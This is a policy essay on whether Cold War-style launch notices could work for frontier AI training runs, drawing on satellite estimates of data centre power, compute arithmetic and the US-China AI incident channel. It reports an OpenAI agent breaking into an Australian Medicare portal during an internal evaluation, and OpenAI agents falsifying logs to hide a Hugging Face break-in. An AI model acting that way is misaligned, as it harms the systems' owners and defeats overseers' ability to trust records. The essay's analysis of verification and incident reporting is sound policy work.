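Epoch says its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. In the two cases where it obtained the real cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. When compared with less certain reference figures, the cooling model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of those figures. Epoch adjusted the model partly to fit them, so the range probably makes the model look a little more accurate than it is.

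Mistakes can be much larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its methodology but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, so another team would find it hard to repeat the work exactly.

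Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, puts Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first. The table shows the top four sites and, for comparison, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Computing capacity is given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak performance. The last column is the ratio of the two before it.

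| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.3 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.9 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.8 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 0.8 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 |

With an error factor of 1.4, New Carlisle could have anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 MW (the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average), so the order of the top three sites by power is uncertain. Ranking the sites by computing capacity instead changes the order and puts Colossus 2 first.

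Epoch AI's database now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch estimates that they hold 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%, so more than half may be outside the database. Epoch generally includes a site only if it will reach about 100 MW when complete, though it sets a lower bar outside the United States. A government could find more, since it has its own satellites and isn't limited to the images companies sell or the records local officials publish.

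### Inside one Chinese estimate

The Horinger site shows how much of an estimate comes from pictures and how much from assumptions. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the site from October 2023, when builders began clearing land in three zones. Only two of the zones later had enough cooling for AI work.

The first building was running by 11 June 2025. Epoch's evidence was smears of colour on some of its cooling fans in satellite images. The camera records different colours at slightly different moments, and a spinning fan moves in between. In March 2026 water vapour was visible above the same building. Another building had no vapour and still had a crane over it, so Epoch did not yet count that building as fully operational. By 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building was running by 18 August.

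This work gives dates to within a few months, but the pictures do not show what chips are inside. Epoch infers the chip models from Huawei's supply at the time, and assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use because that is the reported rate for the surrounding district. If the same 170 MW supplied chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Horinger would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000, so an analyst who got the power exactly right but the chips wrong could be off by a factor of 2.5.

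### Following the chips

Chip sales help narrow down what might be inside. In January 2026 Epoch released a database of sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Epoch put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C in the second year. These totals give an upper limit on what Chinese companies can build with Huawei's chips. They also help a rival guess which chips a particular building holds, because Huawei is unlikely to have filled it with a chip it was barely producing.

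A national total doesn't show where the chips went or how they are used there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a requirement that chip providers identify their customers. The article expresses hope that Washington secretly has a better estimate than the one it presents.

### The size of a large training run

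A worked example shows how much hardware a large run needs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which California law calls a model "frontier". Suppose each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips is

10²⁶ / (4×10¹⁴ × 7.8×10⁶) ≈ 32,000.

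At 1.4 kW per chip, they need about 45 MW.

The assumed speed of 4×10¹⁴ operations per second is reasonable for an H100. Epoch's methodology gives a peak of 1.98×10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and half that with more precise 16-bit numbers. The assumed speed is 40% of the 16-bit peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers. At 40% of the 8-bit peak, the run would need only about 16,000 chips and 23 MW.

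The power figure also fits. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 1.45 kW per chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses a lower round figure, 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce the estimate for the run to 32 MW. Cooling and other building loads would add 20% to 50%.

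So 45 MW is a fair middle estimate for chips of that generation. It is about 4% of New Carlisle's power and less than half of Epoch's usual 100 MW cutoff. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an earlier estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. A building with 32,000 H100s would be a large industrial facility, but it would be one of hundreds in its size class. At the same fraction of peak speed, all of Colossus 2 could finish the run in less than three days.

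A run ten times larger would be more conspicuous because it would draw 450 MW for 90 days. Epoch lists at least five sites that could supply that much power, one of them in Malaysia. This narrows the search considerably if the whole run takes place at one site, but it doesn't have to. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough computing power to train that model, so the company spread the work over several.

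### Seeing the building, guessing the work

An outsider who finds a site, measures its power and identifies its chips still doesn't know what the chips are doing. The same machines can run experiments, train a new model or answer questions from users of an old one. Some also do ordinary cloud computing for other companies.

It may also be unclear who is using a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates the site's power, computing capacity and cost, but labels its link to Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, "speculative". Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, although the site's owner, SpaceXAI, develops rival models. Companies often keep such rental agreements secret.

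DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia where it plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that people familiar with the plan say the chips are for inference, meaning running finished models for users, and that DeepSeek has no plans at present to train models on them. From above, the site could look like preparation for a very large training run. A foreign government would have to believe those people or find its own sources, and DeepSeek could decide later to train models there without altering the building.

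A laboratory may use most of its computing for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. According to Epoch AI, media reports indicate that OpenAI did so in 2024. Some of those experiments would have been smaller training runs, so even an insider might be unsure when development of a particular model began.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that thermal images can identify a data centre in use, because constant computing and cooling may keep it in a narrow temperature range all day. The images are much less useful for showing which jobs it is doing. Average power consumption at the sites Epoch covers is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. At New Carlisle, the difference between 60% and 80% is about 200 MW, more than four times the power of the example run.

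For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues reviewed the wider range of methods and interviewed 18 experts. They think measurements such as power draw may help distinguish AI development from deployment but are too coarse to show which kind of development is under way. They class satellite images and open-source information as supplements to stronger methods, because these sources cannot verify any part of an agreement on their own. The working paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

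*How to Catch a GPU* discusses more specialised methods, including using signals intelligence to look for network traffic typical of a large training run, and other sensors to pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from the equipment. It describes those other sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion about a site, not to search for one. Their operators would therefore already know where to look, the same advantage a ship or aircraft had when given advance notice of a missile test.

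### Staff, papers and the finished model

People also leave public traces. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in three papers on AI models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, leaving out Microsoft staff, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The totals aren't comparable because the companies define a contributor differently, but each group is far too large to keep every detail secret. Recruitment can also show what a company is trying to do. For example, if a company suddenly began looking for people who can link distant clusters, that would suggest a very large training run.

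Papers are less dependable because companies choose what to include and when to publish. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed the contributors but left out the training compute. It came out with the model, months after training had finished, so it gave rivals no advance warning.

Once a company releases a model, anyone with access can test what it does. If the company also publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), outsiders can measure its size and run it themselves. This can be very good evidence of capability, and is probably the best an outsider will get. But it arrives later than any other outside evidence, and the company may already have used the model internally for months.

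Even testers who can ask a model thousands of questions may not learn which chips trained it. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* could only assess whether that was technically plausible, using technical papers, industry reports and a leaked transcript.

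### When the better model used less compute

Measuring a rival's training runs would be most useful if more compute reliably produced a more capable model. Over long periods, compute has been a fair guide to capability. OpenAI historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, and each was clearly better than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern.

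Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it performed better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch estimated this from outside the company and says the exact numbers are uncertain.

The explanation lies in how OpenAI divided the work between pre-training and post-training. Pre-training teaches a model general patterns from a huge dataset, and post-training then improves how it reasons and responds. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for reasoning models then made post-training far more productive, so reaching a given level of performance took roughly a tenth as much pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and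 $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

A foreign agency that had measured both final runs perfectly would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order. There were other cases in which the biggest run didn't produce the best model. Most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute of the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year.

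The finding is less of a problem for a rival tracking a company's overall computing capacity. Epoch thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, based on projections that OpenAI's spending on research computing would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A rival that tracked all of OpenAI's data centres and ignored individual runs would at least have known that the company was expanding its research. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, so it treated GPT-5 as a temporary exception.

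### Could intelligence agencies find out the rest?

States have sources of information besides satellites and published papers. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed likely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The threat depends on knowing what the rival is doing.

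Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that frontier data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to get their information. Spying on rival AI work is already part of intelligence agencies' job. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research completely. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to notice the recursion.

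*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre involves many people who might talk, including researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. An informant or a hacked account could reveal what the machines at Horinger are for, which a photograph does not show.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is the fullest published criticism on this point. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine edited by Hendrycks, whose idea it criticises. Arnold argues that compute, chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter as much. He adds that a breakthrough might come faster than an intelligence agency could confirm it, and that the work is spread over many laboratories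 and sites.

He worries that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, or might miss a new design altogether. The first error could lead to needless sabotage and retaliation. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly objects that the proposal's red lines are "unclear and unmonitorable".

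Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. It needed much less infrastructure than leading American models, and officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them. This is good evidence that agencies can miss important progress, but it doesn't show that they had no way to notice it, since DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and a detailed paper on the underlying model in December. As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, analysts may have given the subject too little priority.

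Arnold agrees that security at American laboratories is "shockingly lax" and thinks China may find it easier to learn American secrets than the United States does to learn Chinese ones. Chinese companies publish more of their models, which helps foreign analysts, but he expects their laboratories to be harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the government. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about weak security therefore applies more to what Beijing can learn than to what Washington can.

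Baker and colleagues take a middle position, counting national intelligence among six main ways to verify an AI agreement but calling its effectiveness unclear. It has precedents, and a state may be able to do it alone. But a secret project would be harder to penetrate if the government limited it to a few well-vetted people, and automation could reduce the number of people who know enough to give it away. Third parties would also find intelligence hard to check, as allies did when the US and UK predicted the invasion of Ukraine without showing their evidence.

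Another drawback of espionage in AI is that an intruder with enough access to check a laboratory's work may also be able to copy the model, whereas filming a missile's re-entry from a ship did not involve getting hold of the missile. In Arnold's view, monitoring a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing the secrets needed to overtake it. The laboratory has to treat both as theft, so it will tighten security even against an agency that only wants reassurance.

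Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal, MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem of detecting a breakthrough in time. They want states to add agreed transparency and verification later, which suggests that they don't expect spying to be enough indefinitely.

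Past cases can't settle how long the final stage would last, so it can only be forecast. The policy analyst David Abecassis, another critic quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, thinks an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks. Commercial images of Horinger show only that one building opened some time between early March and mid-May. A government could photograph the site more often, but a laboratory could hand its research over to AI systems on machines it already had, leaving no new building to photograph.

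## Which features of the Cold War notices fail to carry over to frontier AI?

Suppose the United States and China copied the 1988 launch agreement and promised to notify each other 24 hours before every large AI training run. The invented notice below announces a run at New Carlisle, Indiana. Unlike a launch notice, it includes a figure for training compute, because the two governments would need some measure of size to decide which runs to announce.

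| Field | Invented entry | Counterpart in 1988 | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Training starts between 1 and 4 March 2027 | Planned launch date, valid for four days | Almost nothing: the site gives off heat before, during and after the run |
| Place | New Carlisle campus | Launch area | That the campus exists and roughly how much power it has, but not that the run is there |
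| Size | 10²⁶ FLOP over about 90 days | None | Only an upper limit, from the power supply and the likely chips |
| Expected result | Better than the company's current model at writing software | Impact area | Nothing until outsiders can use the model |

Satellite images set only a very loose upper limit on how much compute a company could use. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, the 818,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to New Carlisle could perform about 2.5×10²⁷ operations in 90 days. The company could therefore use 25 times the compute it declared, and its notice would still be consistent with anything a satellite can photograph.

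It would be even harder to prove that someone had failed to give notice of a training run. A missile launch produces a sudden plume, but the first day of a training run looks much like the day before.

Even an honest AI developer would also find it hard to state the expected result accurately. Engineers know before a launch where a missile should land, but developers can't closely predict what a new model will be able to do. If the model turned out to be far better at breaking into computers than the notice suggested, the rival could not tell whether the company had lied or been surprised.

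### Where does a training run begin and end?

A missile launch begins at ignition and ends about half an hour later, but model development has no clear start or end. A company trains a model on general data, trains it further on particular tasks, tests it, lets its own staff use it and may keep training it after release. It may also start from an older model's weights. A notice sent at the beginning would contain little information about the later training, which accounted for much of GPT-5's improvement.

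A model can also affect the outside world before its release. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government health portal. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* in Information Age. *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* in Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI called the work an "internal evaluation". Notices at the start of training and at release would not have given timely warning of the break-in, because it happened between the two.

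Careful drafting can solve part of the problem. The European Union's AI Act counts all the compute used to train a general-purpose model, and a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will, so the exact starting date matters less. When a company further trains someone else's model, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat that company as the provider of a new model only if the further training uses more than a third of the original compute.

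A regulator can enforce such rules because it can demand a company's records, which a rival government can't do. That government would also have trouble catching a company that stopped at 30% or split one large project into several smaller ones, much as Russia could split an exercise among several commands.

### A threshold that keeps moving

The 1988 agreement needed no threshold because it covered every launch of a long-range missile. The European agreements needed one, and their threshold of 9,000 troops has lasted since 1992, partly because the fighting value of a brigade changes slowly. The value of a given amount of compute changes much faster, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

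If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/rᵗ after t years. With r = 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7×10²⁴, in three years. The 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example needed about 32,000 chips and 45 MW for 90 days. An equivalent run three years later would need about 1,200 of the same chips and less than 2 MW over the same period, which many ordinary data centres could supply.

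Estimates of r vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The data covered 2012 to 2023 and measured how well models predict text, so they missed the recent gains from reasoning techniques. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the compute needed falls fourfold each year.

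| Estimate | Fall each year | Compute after three years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 1.7×10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8 times | 4.4×10²⁴ |
| Amodei | 4 times | 1.6×10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 6.8×10²³ |

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a rough estimate far above this range. It covers how fast the compute requirement falls for later developers matching an existing capability, which is the relevant rate when a rival is catching up. A sixtyfold annual fall would be hard to sustain for three years, but a single year of it would reduce 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.7×10²⁴.

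The parties could lower the threshold every year, but they would have to agree on the rate, which experts dispute, and the notices would gradually extend to many smaller companies. The European states lowered their troop threshold for notices in 1986 and again in 1992, but have not agreed on another cut since.

An agreement could instead cover only the largest runs and let the threshold rise with them. If those runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 125 times larger after three years, while matching today's best models would take 1/27 of the compute it takes now. Such a threshold would soon miss every new model that only matched today's best. That may be acceptable if both governments mainly fear new capabilities, but it would be a poor rule if they fear that many more groups will acquire a model that can already help with a serious cyberattack.

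### Companies that find out late

The government that owes notice of a missile launch also orders the launch, except in accidents such as India's stray BrahMos missile. Companies, however, own most frontier models, and they may not know what their models have done.

The Australian case shows how long that can last. OpenAI had asked its agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to Information Age. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

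OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, and later attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day, and its staff saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office, the country's cyber security coordinator and its AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email.

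The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, put the delay before the email at 84 days. OpenAI may have known for only about the last four weeks. A legal deadline and a duty officer could have saved most of those weeks and most of the nine days that followed. They would not have helped before August, because for much of the summer of 2026 nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report. Norway's 1995 notice, by contrast, got stuck in a Russian ministry.

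Australia's own systems had not detected the breach either, and Albanese said the investigation would also look at why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). By contrast, Pakistan's radars had tracked the BrahMos missile before India said anything.

Governments can give notice of private companies' activities. In 2010 the United States promised other members of the Hague Code notice of commercial space launches, which it could do because an American company needs a federal licence to launch a rocket. The United States has no such licence for training an AI model. An order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 set up reporting to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

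Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has wide power over technology companies, but it divides AI oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no single specialised body for AI safety.

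Lee and Hedlin add that the voluntary accord leading American companies signed with the White House in September 2026 sets no deadline for reporting to a regulator. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models. They also promised controls to keep models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways". Such controls might have uncovered the Medicare breach sooner, but the company would find out first, and the government would still depend on the company to report it.

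### Sensors and the right to use them

The United States and China have no agreement like the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to protect their means of watching each other's AI projects. Both have satellites that can photograph data centres, but photographs cannot be used to check most of the information in the notice.

More revealing methods would be hard to protect in the same way. A government gives up little by leaving a foreign satellite alone, because the satellite stays in orbit. It could hardly promise to tolerate an intruder in a laboratory's network who might copy the model while checking the notice. The deterrence proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang goes in the opposite direction, because it relies on a threat to sabotage the projects that the spies are watching.

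In 1988 Moscow signed the launch agreement even though its satellites covered fewer launch areas than American ones. The notices have also continued since New START's pledge not to interfere with satellites ended. Unequal or legally unprotected sensors might therefore be tolerable for AI too, if they could recognise the event. Soviet sensors could recognise many launches, but neither side can yet reliably recognise a training run.

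Promises about the use of AI can be just as hard to check. A satellite can photograph a missile battery, but it can't show whether an officer or a program chose the target. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

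### What the notice would give away

A launch notice reveals a date and two areas, and China considers even that too much to promise the United States routinely. A useful training notice would reveal more. Competitors could learn from it when a company's next model is due and how much compute the company thinks it needs. The expected result might be the most valuable detail, because learning that an approach works can save a rival months of trying others. The US government restricts China's access to advanced chips to preserve the American lead in AI, so it would be awkward for it to persuade American companies to send their plans to the Chinese government.

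Much of the information is already public, because companies announce new campuses and county offices publish permits. A notice giving only a range, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, would reveal little about a company's methods, and governments could keep it confidential, as members of the Hague Code do. But the Chinese government could guess most of what such a notice contained. To learn anything new, it would need the details that companies most want to protect, and to verify them it would need even more detail.

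Incident reports carry a different risk, because they can describe a working attack. OpenAI's email to Services Australia explained that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. Anyone who saw the email before the agency repaired the portal could have looked for the same weakness. OpenAI puts cases that affect other organisations on what it calls a "Slow Track" for publication, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this track allows delays for security reasons.

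That is a reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim. A government whose server has a security flaw needs the technical details at once. A rival that was not a target could wait for those details, and might need only a short message saying that an agent had acted without authorisation and the company had stopped it.

### What would a rival misread?

A training run lasts for weeks or months, and nobody is likely to mistake it for an incoming strike, so no officer has to judge within minutes whether an attack has begun.

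An accurate notice may also be less reassuring for AI training than for a test launch. A launch notice calms the receiver because the test is harmless to it. From a training notice, the receiver might learn that a rival is about to build a much more capable model, which could be exactly what it fears. If it believed that the winner of the race would gain a lasting military advantage, honest notices could make it more inclined to speed up or attempt sabotage. Silence is also dangerous because, as Arnold worried, a government might mistake an ordinary cloud project for a race to superintelligence. But if the receiver could not check a notice, it would do little to correct that mistake.

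AI agents that break into foreign computers come much closer to the Cold War danger. A government that finds an intruder from an American company's servers may wonder whether American intelligence sent it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says the leaders of both countries should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

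Both governments have a reason to prevent a runaway AI agent's attack from being mistaken for one that a government ordered. But an incident notice comes after the attack, from the government already under suspicion, and that government could blame a runaway agent even if it had ordered the attack itself.

A message claiming an accident is stronger evidence if it arrives before the victim has noticed the intruder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the victim at first thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If senders claim an accident after being discovered in 90% of real accidents and 80% of deliberate attacks, the claim moves the odds only from 1:1 to 9:8 in favour of an accident. But if the message comes before the victim has noticed anything in 50% of accidents and only 1% of deliberate attacks, because an undetected attacker has little reason to confess, an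 early message raises the odds of an accident to 50:1.

OpenAI's message to Australia came late, but before the Australian government had found the breach, which makes the company's account easier to believe. Finding such incidents faster would therefore make notices more credible as well as more useful.

After that, the victim would want evidence, and the obvious source is the company's logs, which automatically record what its agents did. These can be less dependable than a film shot from a ship's deck. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI agents tried to hide their break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by falsifying logs. An honest company could therefore unknowingly pass on a false record. The victim's own network records would be a better check, if the victim kept them.

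### Proposals that do not need to detect training

The parts of the Cold War system most useful for AI are a permanent channel, regular meetings of experts and prompt notice of accidents, none of which requires a rival to recognise a training run from outside. Several proposals draw on them.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The proposed agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, would set rules for military vehicles that operate without direct human control, especially at sea and in the air. The rules would make the vehicles' behaviour more predictable and make it clearer whether a commander had intended a vehicle's actions.

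Another ship or aircraft would often be close enough to witness a breach of those rules, which is also what made the naval agreement checkable. But a software update can change a drone's behaviour overnight, so past encounters would be a weaker guide to its conduct than they were to a Soviet captain's. The proposal would also help little when a commercial AI agent enters a government website and nobody is watching.

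A workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, part of the University of California, looked at commercial models more directly. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), describe six measures:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- published descriptions of models and their limits
- watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated content
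- joint exercises and attempts to find a model's weaknesses
- sharing datasets and tests

The list does not include advance notice of training. The workshop's participants recognised that many of the measures would need companies to take part, because most developers are not governments. Three years later, one of the workshop's hosts took about four weeks to tell Australia about an incident that its own staff had recorded, so supporting a measure in principle was not enough.

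In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed an emergency channel with China modelled on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Her plan also includes federal safety standards and reporting of serious failures, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. The domestic measures matter as much as the hotline, because Washington can't warn Beijing about failures that companies don't report.

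### The US–China channel

The United States and China had already agreed on a channel. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government published a matching text on 26 September, with "AI" in place of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

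Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy interviewed by VOA, thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. A breach like the one in Australia would then qualify. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, which would probably exclude such a breach. A low threshold would produce more messages and give both sides practice using the channel, but it might make serious warnings harder to notice among minor ones.

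Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would probably also need technical staff for the channel. By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1987 agreement on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers covered details as small as matching fax machines.

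American politics limits what the channel can become. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Exchanging warnings with Beijing does not require that kind of regulation. A law making American companies report their incidents would not be globalist either, but his administration has so far preferred a voluntary accord. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, though he thought dialogue could still help as a confidence-building measure.

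Expert meetings could make the channel more useful between emergencies. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement, naval officers reviewed each year's cases together and sometimes changed how their crews behaved. AI specialists could do the same with incident reports, and ask why one company found a breach in a day while another took two months. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis begins. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

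In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggested that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would be easier to compare than training runs, because each government could show the other its written requirements without handing over a company's model. Showing that companies followed the requirements would be harder.

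The two countries' armed forces already hold meetings of this kind. A working group on maritime safety met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The planned memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

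It is less clear whether the AI exchange took place on time. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan, said that both sides had confirmed the exchange for 27 November, and that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, had chaired the first dialogue in September. By early December, neither government seems to have said publicly that the second had taken place.
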